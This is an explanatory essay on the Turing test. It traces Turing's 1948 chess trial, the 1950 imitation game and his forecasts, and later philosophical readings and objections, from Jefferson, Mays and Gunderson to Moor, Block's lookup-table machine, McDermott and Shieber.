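# How readings of the Turing test have changed as computers grew more powerful, 1950 to 2026

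## Turing's imitation game and his forecast for the year 2000

The Turing test is a way of judging whether a machine can think by holding a typed conversation with it. A person exchanges messages with unseen partners and has to say which is human and which is a machine. The English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), who drew up one of the earliest designs for an electronic computer, proposed the test in 1950. He called it the imitation game, and the name "Turing test" came later. Philosophers and computer scientists have disputed ever since what the game tests, which questions it should allow and what a machine would prove by passing. Over the same period, computing has advanced from the first machines that could hold a program in memory to large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, first to continue a text and then to converse. Some of these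 models now pass controlled versions of the test.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing wrote that answering it would first require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions came from the ordinary use of the words, the answer would have to come from an opinion survey "such as a Gallup poll", which he thought absurd. He therefore replaced the question with a game.

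### The chess trial of 1948

Before the imitation game, Turing described a smaller game, "a little experiment" with chess. It appears near the end of *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in the summer of 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory in London. Copeland (2004) reprints the report in full in *The Essential Turing*.

The experiment takes three men. A and C are rather poor chess players. B works a "paper machine", following the rules of a chess program by hand to find each move. Proudfoot points out in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that paper machines were the only sort of computer freely available in 1948. Turing advised that B should be both a mathematician and a chess player, or he would be too slow. The players use two rooms, with some arrangement for passing moves between them. C plays a game against either A or the paper machine without knowing which, and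 Turing thought that he "may find it quite difficult to tell".

Turing added that this was an idealised form of an experiment he had done. He gave no score and did not say how many games he had arranged, so the trial is better evidence of what he had in mind than of how well the program played. The use of weak players matters because a strong player in A's place would presumably give himself away by winning. C can judge only by the moves, since he cannot ask his opponent why he moved a bishop or talk about anything else.

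Turing wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends on their own state of mind and training as well as on the thing itself, and that a person who has worked out the rules behind its behaviour will be less inclined to call it intelligent. The chess trial illustrated this, since B knows all of these rules and C knows none.

### The game of 1950

Two years later Turing dropped the chess and let the interrogator, who asks the questions and gives the verdict, talk about anything. He explained the new game in two steps, the first without a machine.

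A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions them and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. Asked about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought she would probably do best to tell the truth. She can say that she is the real woman and ask the interrogator to ignore the other player, but this doesn't help, because the man can write the same. Answers arrive in typescript, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter that sends text down a wire), so that tones of voice don't help the interrogator.

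In the second step a machine takes the man's part and has to lead the interrogator to the wrong identification, while the human player still helps the interrogator. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" in this game as in the game between the man and the woman. Later in the paper he restated the game with a man as player B, and scholars still disagree over whether the machine has to pass for a woman or simply for a human being.

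Turing called the hidden players "witnesses". In a three-party test, the interrogator compares a human witness and a machine witness side by side. In a two-party test, the interrogator faces a single witness and has to say "human" or "machine". The chess trial was a two-party test, and a restricted one because it fixed the subject in advance. The 1950 game is an unrestricted three-party test.

Turing limited contact to text because he wanted a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Witnesses may brag about their strength or their charms, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. He thought that questions and answers could still bring in almost any field of human activity, and his sample questions cover poetry, chess and arithmetic. The witness declines to write a sonnet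 on the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. It answers a chess problem with a mating move after fifteen seconds. It takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but he wrote later in the paper that a machine programmed for this game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise unmask it.

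Turing also described a two-party version of the game, and noted that examiners already used it under the name of *viva voce* (an oral examination) to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His sample conversation goes well beyond small talk. The witness has written a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day, and the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness answers that it would not scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick probably would not mind the comparison, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

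The human has an advantage in this game, as Turing himself pointed out. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it loses every game. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play well. Failure therefore proves little about whether a machine thinks, and the interesting question is what follows from success.

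### Which machines may play

Turing allowed only digital computers to play the machine's part in the game. He would have liked to permit any engineering technique, including experimental methods that left builders unable to explain satisfactorily how their machines worked. But a rule that wide might have let in a human being grown from a single cell, and he did not think people would call growing one the construction of a thinking machine.

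Restricting the game to digital computers was less limiting than it seems. Turing considered machines that move between a finite number of distinct states, where the current state and any incoming signal determine the next state. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can use a table of these steps to work out what such a machine would do and give the same answers. One general-purpose computer can therefore imitate any machine of this kind, which is why Turing called digital computers "universal". He did not need to compare different designs, so he could ask whether a single computer, with adequate storage, suitable speed and the right program, could play the game satisfactorily.

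Several computers were already running in 1950, and Turing anticipated the suggestion that someone should try the experiment with a number of interrogators and count their correct identifications. He answered that he was asking whether there were "imaginable computers which would do well", not whether the computers of the day would.

### The forecasts

Turing believed that in about fifty years computers could be programmed to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or about 125 megabytes.

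Someone who guesses blindly between two witnesses is right half the time, so interrogators who could not tell the machine from a human would be right about 50 per cent of the time. Turing made a weaker forecast, that interrogators would take the machine for the human in at least three games out of ten, which still allowed them to do clearly better than chance. Copeland notes that some later writers have reversed the figure and credited Turing with predicting that computers would deceive the interrogator 70 per cent of the time.

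Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his forecast, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He expected the main difficulty to be programming. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to about 1.1 billion digits, close to his figure for storage. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

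Turing also made a forecast about people. He believed the question "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he expected that by the end of the century the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that a person could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This forecast could come true or fail regardless of how well machines played the imitation game. A survey could check it, although Turing had refused to let a survey settle the original question.

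Turing returned to the subject twice on BBC radio. In a May 1951 talk, he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was replying. He gave no percentage or time limit, and said this was only his opinion.

The second occasion was a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, which the BBC recorded on 10 January 1952 and first broadcast four days later. Here Turing changed the game so that a jury questions one hidden witness at a time, and the machine passes if a considerable proportion of the jury believe that it is a man. The jurors should not be experts on machines. Each has to judge several times, and sometimes the witness really is a man, because otherwise a juror could say "It must be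 a machine" every time without proper thought. Jurors may ask anything, such as what the witness had for breakfast, and may also make accusations, as barristers do in court. The machine may pause before it answers or make spelling mistakes.

Newman then said he would like to attend such a match and perhaps make up some of the questions, but supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing agreed: "at least 100 years, I should say." That puts the date at 2052 or later.

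The 1952 estimate of 100 years is hard to reconcile with the 1950 forecast, since that game had no forbidden subjects either. Copeland thinks the two concern different levels of success. He takes the 1952 remark to be about a machine that deceives jurors as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman, which is a higher standard than three games in ten. Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, in IEEE Spectrum, calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000, and treats the 100 years as his real estimate for the test. Copeland's reading fits the 1950 text well, because Turing tied his percentage there to an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. It fits less well with Newman's words, which were about a machine standing "any chance" at all. Part of the gap may come from who asks the questions. Newman, a mathematician who worked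 with computers, was imagining himself as the questioner, and Turing's own rule about experts would have kept him off the jury. The 1951 talk is still hard to fit with the others, because it combines a high standard with an early date.

The forecast is separate from the test on any of these readings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the percentage, the length of the questioning and the number of exchanges are all adjustable, and Turing fixed figures only for his prediction. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the test itself had no set duration or number of games. If no computer had come near the 70 per cent mark by 2000, Turing would have been wrong about the speed of progress, but the game might still have been a good test.

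### Whether the test is good and whether a computer could pass it

Turing makes two separate claims in his paper. The first is that the game is a good test of thinking, so a machine that plays it well gives people a reason to say that it thinks. The second is that a digital computer could play it well. The first claim is a matter for argument about what thinking is, but the second is a factual claim that people can test by building such a computer.

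A person can accept either claim and reject the other, and Turing's critics included people of both kinds. Some cited results in mathematical logic, including one of his own, which show that any digital computer will answer some questions wrongly or never answer them. They concluded that human minds can do something that machines cannot. Turing thought that most of these critics would accept the game as a basis for discussion, though they doubted that a machine could win it. He replied that nobody had proved that humans are free of similar limits.

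Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing took this as a denial that the test was valid. He argued that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and by the same reasoning nobody could be sure that other people think. He believed that most supporters of the argument would accept the test rather than that conclusion.

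In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said he was not claiming at present that machines could pass the test, or that they could not. He proposed only to discuss whether they could, a question he considered different from whether machines think but "near enough for our present purpose". More memory and better programs could settle whether a machine can pass, but not, by themselves, whether it felt anything when it wrote the sonnet, which is what Jefferson wanted to know.

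## Early readings: a definition of thinking or evidence for it

For a quarter of a century after Turing's paper, no program could hold an open conversation, so philosophers could only argue about what it would mean for a machine to pass the imitation game. Some read Turing as defining thinking as success in the game, while others took him to mean that success would be good evidence of thinking. A single imaginary machine that passes without thinking would refute the definition but not the claim about evidence, because good evidence can sometimes mislead.

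### Jefferson's sonnet and the oral examination

The argument began the year before Turing's paper appeared. On 9 June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who later joined Turing on the radio, received the Lister Medal and lectured to the Royal College of Surgeons (Crosthwaite, 2011, *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*). The lecture was printed as *The Mind of Mechanical Man* (1949). In a postscript added in 1960, Jefferson claimed that the lecture was the first paper by a neurologist faced with the new electronic machines.

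Jefferson required that a machine write a sonnet from feeling and know that it had written it. He accepted that a machine could "artificially signal" pleasure or grief, which he called an easy contrivance. But he denied that any mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused, or be warmed by flattery. He also warned that the idea of thinking like machines lends itself to political dogmas hostile to human happiness and erodes religious belief (quoted in Gonçalves, 2020, *Machines will think*).

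Turing and Jefferson argued in person later that year. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, describes two sessions of a seminar on "Mind and Machine" at Manchester's philosophy department, in October and December 1949. According to a Christmas postcard from one participant, Turing, Jefferson, Max Newman and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi attended the December session. Gonçalves traces the test, including Turing's move from chess to conversation, to this controversy.

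Turing's first answer, in 1950, was that such a demand would put other people's minds in doubt too. Instead of arguing about that, people adopt what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". His argument plainly implies that the convention should extend to machines, though he did not say so outright.

Turing's other answer was the viva on the sonnet. He took Jefferson's "easy contrivance" to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. A recording plays the same lines whatever the examiner asks, so a few questions would expose it. In the exchange about the summer's day, each new question depends on the previous answer. To respond well, the witness needs a sense of metre, some idea of what it would mean to compare a lover to winter, and enough knowledge of Dickens to connect Mr Pickwick with Christmas.

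This is a good reply to the suspicion that the machine is only a parrot. It also partly meets Jefferson's condition that the machine should know what it has written, since an examiner would normally accept such answers from a student as proof of that knowledge. It does not address his condition about feeling. Turing conceded that there is a mystery about consciousness, but did not think anyone had to solve it before deciding whether machines can think.

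### Mays and the behaviourist reading

In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), Wolfe Mays, a Manchester philosopher who had taken part in the 1949 seminars, treated the imitation game as a definition of thinking and called its criterion "behaviourist". Behaviourism is the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. On this reading, if a machine converses like a person, it thinks, and there is nothing further to find out about whether it does.

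Mays accepted that people have private experiences, and he complained that "thinking", redefined in this way, has little in common with what people ordinarily mean by the word. He cited the dictionary, which describes a machine as lacking life, consciousness and will. This argument is weak because it relies on the meaning of a word, and Turing had already declined to be bound by ordinary usage. Mays's better point was that Turing had redefined only one word. Turing's paper also describes machines that make decisions and learn from punishments and rewards, and Mays wondered whether punishing a machine amounts to more than switching its power off and on.

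Mays defended Jefferson against both of Turing's replies. He argued that a person can know his own mind directly and other people's minds indirectly, so Jefferson did not have to choose between accepting the game and doubting that anyone else thinks. In response to the viva, Mays read Jefferson's remark as a claim about causes. Jefferson wanted the sonnet to come from thoughts and feelings, and good answers do not prove that thoughts and feelings produced them, since they might come from a bank of relays or a regiment of monkeys at typewriters.

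The logic is sound, but the monkeys are a weak rival explanation for a witness that answers well for an hour. A stronger example is the man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin into the racing page, since nobody would credit him with judgement. Mays also imagined a machine that completes intelligence tests faster than children do. He thought no one would seriously call it intelligent, and wrote that "what is important is not what it does, but how it does it".

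Mays then used musical pitch to explain what does connect behaviour with mind. Physicists could identify middle C with 256 vibrations a second only because people could already recognise the note by ear and count the vibrations separately, and repeated observation showed that the two go together. Nobody had done the equivalent work for pain, anger or seeing green. Mays concluded that statements about behaviour never entail statements about the mind, and that anyone can claim at most a relationship of probability between them. He meant this as an objection to Turing, but it is also an outline of the main alternative to the behaviourist reading, which other philosophers did not develop until the 1970s.

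Mays also doubted that anyone would build the machine. He thought engineers were already finding an optimum limit to the size of computers, though he admitted he might be mistaken. He suggested that a machine to imitate the brain might have to be as large as the Empire State Building and draw its power from Niagara Falls, and he expected it to remain a subject for science-fiction magazines. Advances in computing have since removed this doubt. His arguments about causes and probability do not depend on the machine's size, and they apply to any computer that passes the test.

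### Why the behaviourist reading stuck

Turing's wording encouraged readers to take the test as a definition of thinking. He called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a test of observable performance, as a behaviourist would have done. The timing also encouraged this reading. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, notes that behaviourism was popular in the 1940s and 1950s, and that scientists often use "operational" definitions, which define a thing by the procedure used to study it.

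In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who had recently given artificial intelligence its name, praised Turing's "definition" of thinking for being operational or, in the psychologists' word, behaviouristic. They also objected that a machine could in principle satisfy it by looking up every reply in a complete dictionary. Most philosophers now credit this objection to Ned Block. Copeland points out that it works only if the test is a definition, because a definition has to hold in every imaginable world, including one with impossibly large dictionaries. Critics therefore had a reason to keep the behaviourist reading, which was easier to attack. That reading was still common half a century after Turing's paper, when French (2000), in *The Turing Test: The First 50 Years*, credited him with "an elegant operational definition of thinking".

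Turing's 1950 paper gives little support to reading the test as a definition of thinking. He offered a "criterion", and he admitted that a machine might think and still lose the game. A definition would have to cover such machines too. Copeland compares passing the test to breathing unaided, which is enough to show that a person is alive, though a person on a ventilator is alive too.

Proudfoot adds that the game would be an odd test for a behaviourist to choose. It measures how often interrogators make mistakes, and a mistake may only show that the interrogator is gullible or the programmer lucky. Someone who cared only about behaviour could give the machine a series of mental tasks and mark the results, with no human rival and no deception.

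Turing himself addressed this question in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952. He said that he did not want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He did not see why the speakers needed to agree on a definition. The discussion was broadcast, but according to Copeland the text was not published until 1999, so for most of the period in which the behaviourist reading took hold, philosophers had only the 1950 paper to go on.

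### Gunderson's rocks and his vacuum cleaner

The American philosopher Keith Gunderson attacked the test in *The Imitation Game*, a 1964 article in Mind, the journal that had published Turing's paper. He argued that something other than thinking might lead to success in the game, and that playing it well is only one skill.

He wrote a parody to make his complaint about causes. It follows Turing's opening pages closely, but he changed the question to whether rocks can imitate. A man and a woman sit on one side of a wall, and a third player sits on the other. The wall has a small opening near the floor, half for the man and half for the woman. The third player puts a foot through, one of them steps on it, and the third player has to judge who it was from the feel of the step. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help.

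Gunderson then replaced the man with a box of rocks. When an electric eye detects a foot coming through the man's side of the opening, the box drops a rock on the toe. A mechanism then pulls the rock back up so that the third player doesn't hear it roll. If the third player answers wrongly as often as before, then by Turing's reasoning rocks can imitate. Gunderson also copied Turing's forecast, predicting boxes with such large rock-storage capacities that the average player would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly after five minutes of toe-stepping.

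Nobody believes that a falling rock is imitating a man who is imitating a woman. Imitation is done on purpose, as Mays had said when he denied that a player piano mimics a pianist. The box has the right effect on the toe without imitating anyone. Gunderson made the same point with John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The drill went on digging tunnels after John Henry was gone, which showed that digging tunnels does not take muscles, not that the drill had them. Winning the imitation game might likewise show that a machine can fool people in conversation without thinking.

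This defeats the behaviourist reading, because it is a case where the performance is right and the conclusion is false. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a pass is evidence of thinking. The toe-stepping game is a very poor test, since a single bump carries hardly any information and the player cannot follow it up. A player who could ask for two light steps and then a heavy one would discover the box at once. Turing's interrogator can make requests like that throughout, and the parody gives no example of anything other than thinking that could produce good answers to them.

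Gunderson illustrates his objection about the single skill with a story about a vacuum cleaner salesman. The salesman tells a housewife that his machine is "all-purpose" and shows her that it picks up a bit of dust. When she asks what else it can do, he does not see what more she could want. She had expected an all-purpose machine to pick up straw, paper and mud as well. For Gunderson, thinking also covers many different activities, so a machine that does well at one of them, such as answering questions in a game, has demonstrated only part of what thinking involves.

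The comparison would be fair to the chess trial of 1948, where the player could learn only how the machine played chess. It is much less fair to the game of 1950, in which the interrogator chooses the subject and can change it at any moment, like a housewife who can keep choosing messes until she is satisfied. The viva on the sonnet alone draws on several abilities within a few lines.

The idea that conversation tests a general ability is also much older than Turing. Gonçalves recounts Descartes's 1637 argument that a machine's mechanism fits it for one function, while human reason serves in every situation, so no machine could match the variety of what people do and say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gunderson among the earliest writers to find Turing's test foreshadowed in Descartes. Turing accepted that variety matters but denied that machines must lack it. He wrote that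 the complaint that a machine cannot have much diversity of behaviour was just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity. On this view, the one-skill objection was fair for the small machines of the day but need not apply to larger ones.

### Moor's inductive reading

James Moor, another American philosopher, denied in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976) that Turing had defined thinking. He proposed treating the game as an inductive test, in which a pass is good evidence that a machine thinks, but later findings can outweigh it.

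Moor argued that people believe others think because this belief is part of a theory that explains what others do. The theory supposes that information processes go on inside them, though nobody observes these processes directly. Turing had based the belief in other minds on a polite convention, but Moor gave a reason for it. According to Moor, someone could come to know in the same way that a computer thinks, if its behaviour calls for the same explanation.

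A pass is then stronger evidence the more demanding the games were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the machine must repeatedly survive questioning by someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine. Passing one short game proves little because it could be luck. Repeated success is stronger evidence because luck is a less likely explanation, although cheating could still explain it.

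On Moor's inductive reading, poor performances in later games can weaken the evidence that a machine thinks. Proudfoot considers this an advantage, since an impressive performance in one game does not oblige anyone to ignore the later ones. A definition has no natural way to handle such a mixed record, because either the machine thought when it met the standard or the standard was wrong.

Moor's reading avoids the charge of behaviourism because it separates thinking from the evidence for it. On his reading, thinking is a process inside the machine, and conversation is a sign of it, much as a high temperature is a sign of infection. A machine might pass without thinking, but any kind of evidence can mislead. Proudfoot objects that Turing did not locate thinking in inner processes. Her objection concerns what Turing believed, though, and Moor's reading could be the best use of the test even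 if Turing did not share it.

Mays and Moor agree that the connection between behaviour and mind is only probable, but they disagree about how anyone could know the probability. Mays wanted the connection established as it was for middle C, by observing both sides separately, which a person can do with minds only in his own case. Moor did not require this. He treated other people's thinking like the many unseen things that scientists accept because they explain what people do see. Moor's position is stronger, because Mays's standard would make it hard to justify believing that one's neighbours think. But Moor's argument requires thinking to be the best available explanation of the conversation, and a computer's conversation may have a competing explanation, since its builders can describe the program.

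The two readings differ over a machine that a person secretly operates. Turing mentioned this trick in a lecture of about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes. He said that arranging a machine's experiences to give it a form planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating", almost on a par with putting a man inside the machine. Suppose that a machine wins a hundred games, and a technician then finds a cable running from it to the next room, where a woman has been typing all the answers.

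A strict behaviourist reading implies that the machine thinks, since its replies were as good as anyone could wish. A careful behaviourist will answer that the machine was never disposed to converse, because it falls silent when someone cuts the cable. But it also falls silent when someone cuts the power lead. To explain why only the first cut matters, the behaviourist has to say what passes along each wire, and that means looking at how the answers were produced, as Mays had insisted.

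Moor's reading gives the ordinary verdict that the interrogators drew a reasonable conclusion from good evidence, but were wrong and should withdraw it. They can still conclude that a thinker produced the answers, though she was not in the machine. The case is easy because everyone already agrees that the woman thinks. If the technician finds a program running and no cable, the discovery is much harder to interpret. Mays would have counted it against the machine, because he saw mechanical routine as nearly the opposite of thinking. Moor could not count it against the machine in advance, because the program might be carrying out the very processes that his theory supposes in people.

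## Memory and speed: whether a table of stored answers could pass

The simplest program the technician could find in the machine is a lookup table, which stores a ready-made reply for every possible conversation so far. The program only finds the entry that matches the conversation and types the reply. If it could pass the imitation game, a pass would be poor evidence of thinking. Whether it could pass depends on how much a computer can store and how fast it can search. In his 1950 paper, Turing estimated the memory and speed a machine would need to win.

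### Turing's estimate and the machines since

Turing compared his figure of 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, with the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which he put at 2 × 10⁹ digits, and with the human brain, for which estimates ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵. He favoured the lower estimates and thought that only a small part of the brain's storage was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He considered a store of 10⁷ digits practicable with the techniques of 1950, so his figure for the game was about a hundred times what engineers could already build.

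| Year | Machine or model | Binary digits | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Manchester computer | about 165,000 | Turing's 1950 paper |
| 1962 | IBM 7094 | about 1.2 million | 32,768 words of 36 digits |
| 1976 | Cray-1 | about 67 million | 1,048,576 words of 64 digits |
| 1985 | Cray-2 | about 17 billion | 268,435,456 words of 64 digits |
| 2024 | LLaMa-3.1-405B | about 6.5 trillion | 405 billion parameters of 16 digits |

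The Manchester figure covers all of that computer's storage, while the IBM and Cray figures cover the largest main memory available. LLaMa-3.1-405B is a Meta language model that has since taken part in controlled Turing tests. Its figure is the space taken up by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Manchester figure is about 6,000 times smaller than Turing's 10⁹, and the LLaMa figure is about 6,500 times larger.

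Large computers passed 10⁹ digits of memory around 1985, some fifteen years before the date in Turing's forecast. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the programs that entered the yearly contests of the 1990s fell far short of that forecast, so memory alone was not enough. Turing had also written that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ digits. LLaMa's size does not refute him, because a smaller program might also be enough.

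Turing was further off about speed, at least for language models. He thought computers probably did not need to become faster, since some of their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. A model like LLaMa performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word, or piece of a word, that it produces. A computer doing a thousand multiplications a second would need about thirteen years to produce each one.

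A lookup table, by contrast, does almost no arithmetic when the interrogator types a question, but it has to store every answer beforehand.

### Block's machine

The objection goes back to Shannon and McCarthy's remark about a complete dictionary of replies. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber quotes the remark in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) as apparently the first sketch of the argument. Shannon and McCarthy concluded that a definition of thinking has to mention how a machine produces its replies, much as Mays had argued in 1952.

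They gave the idea only a few sentences. The American philosopher Ned Block developed it into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which began by strengthening the view he meant to attack. Critics of behaviourism usually objected that a paralysed person can think without doing anything, and that a good actor can fake pain. To meet these objections, Block's stronger version treated intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person keeps this capacity, and it is hard to see how an actor could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

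He then described a machine that has the capacity. Its design starts with every string of sentences that a typist could type within an hour, a finite but enormous collection. A large and clever team goes through the collection and keeps each string that reads as a conversation in which one party always makes sense. To make the machine sound like one person throughout, the team might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give if her nephew asked her silly questions by teletype.

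The team records these strings on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The interrogator answers, and the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is over. In a neater version, the strings form a tree, with a branch for each remark the interrogator might make and a single reply on each branch.

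The machine is designed to reply sensibly to anything, but Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for that same conversation. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

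Block denied that this argument would rule out intelligence in every machine people design. He replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, just as children do although their parents brought them up. He also denied that he was redefining "intelligent". In his example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Anyone who thought Jones a genius would change their mind on learning this, without changing what they mean by "genius".

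Jones needs the grandmasters to be there, but the machine still works if the team goes home before the interrogator arrives. Block compared the machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because the person at the other end hears the questions. The machine itself has the capacity to reply, so it is a counterexample to the strengthened view and the radio is not.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This is hard to defend for the hour that the tape covers, because Block stipulated that every reply within it makes sense. It is easier to defend if behaviour after the tape runs out also counts. Block answered that the team could make a tape for a test of any given length. But no finite tape would work for every length, and a living person's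 conversation has no length fixed in advance.

Block's machine refutes the claim that sensible conversation is the same thing as intelligence, but it is a much weaker objection to Moor's inductive reading. As Proudfoot notes, a reading obliges us to call the machine intelligent only if it makes success logically sufficient for intelligence. The evidence would be weaker only if the interrogator had some reason to suspect that a table was producing the replies, and that depends on whether anyone could build such a table.

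### How large the table would be

Suppose the interrogator can choose from 10¹⁵ sensible remarks at each turn. This is a modest estimate, since a vocabulary of a thousand words already gives 10¹⁵ five-word sequences, and the machine would have to handle nonsense as well. The table needs one reply for each opening remark, or 10¹⁵ entries. Each reply can be followed by 10¹⁵ further remarks, so two exchanges need 10³⁰ entries, five need 10⁷⁵ and six need 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table for six exchanges would not fit even if every atom held a billion entries.

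The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more careful count in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), a draft of a paper he published the next year. He limited the interrogator to 500 characters a turn. Letters, digits, punctuation and spaces allow about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ messages of that length, nearly all of them gibberish. Requiring words from a list of the 10,000 most common, with a small allowance for names and punctuation, still left about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ messages. The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ in the smallest units that physicists use, so the branches for a single turn would not fit in it, even at one per unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the published paper's figure for 50 exchanges as about 10²²²⁷⁸ nodes, or branching points.

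Those counts leave out timing. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so each reply needs a timing for every character. McDermott's interrogators also must not compare notes, because every conversation uses the same table, and people who asked the same questions would get the same answers. The table would have to grow again if it accounted for the interrogators' own typing rhythms, so that one of them could ask which of two sentences they had typed faster. McDermott chose to ignore that possibility.

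Turing seems to have answered this objection before anyone had published it. In the 1952 broadcast, Newman remarked that a program to find the best move in chess by trying every variation would take an hour or two to write and billions of years to run. Turing said that this time factor was the real technical difficulty. Proudfoot reports that Copeland reads the broadcast as a reply to machines like Block's. On this reading, engineers could not build a table large enough to imitate human conversation, and if they did, it would take years instead of minutes to answer a question.

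The objection that the table would be too large to build concerns physical possibility, but Block's claim was about logical possibility. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Winged pigs are logically possible, while a signal faster than light is physically impossible. A definition of intelligence must hold in every logically possible case, so a definition based on passing the test fails even if the table could never be built. If passing is treated only as evidence of intelligence, the only alternatives that matter are machines that could actually exist, and the table is too large to be one of them.

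Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that his machine's tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that current physics rules this out, because the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, however finely matter divides.

McDermott agrees that nobody could build the table, but he does not accept that it would be as stupid as a toaster. He imagines a future program that models a person's mind. A compiler, the software that converts programs into a form that a computer can run, often speeds a program up by doing part of its work in advance. McDermott argues that a series of automatic steps like these could turn the model into a table with exactly the same replies, without any scriptwriters. The table would be an optimised version of the model, so if the model had thoughts and beliefs, nobody could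 dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table had them too.

One weakness in McDermott's argument is that the work of building the table is finished before the conversation starts. Once the compiler has run through every possible conversation, any thinking the model would have done in them may already be over, and the table retrieves the results as a recording would. But McDermott does show that Block's verdict depends on where the entries came from. The simplicity of the search does not settle the question, because a very simple search could be the last step of a very complicated process.

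### A proof by questioning

Shieber agrees with Block that the table is logically possible and that passing the test therefore cannot strictly prove intelligence. He asks how much weaker the proof has to be for the test to work. His answer uses interactive proofs from theoretical computer science, in which a verifier questions a prover until the chance that the prover is bluffing is as small as the verifier likes.

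His example uses two networks of dots joined by lines. They count as the same network if moving the dots of one, without changing which are joined, gives the other. The prover claims that the two are different, and they are too large for the verifier to check herself. She secretly picks one at random, jumbles its dots and asks him which one she picked. If the networks differ, he can work it out. If they are the same, the jumbled copy could have come from either, and he can only guess. He will be right half the time, so a bluffer's chance of surviving k rounds is 1 in 2ᵏ, or 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds.

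Shieber offers this as an analogy for the Turing test, not a formal proof. The interrogator is the verifier, and the machine has to convince her that it can converse sensibly in general, although she can try only a few conversations. He compares her to someone throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, then red almost certainly covers more than half of the board.

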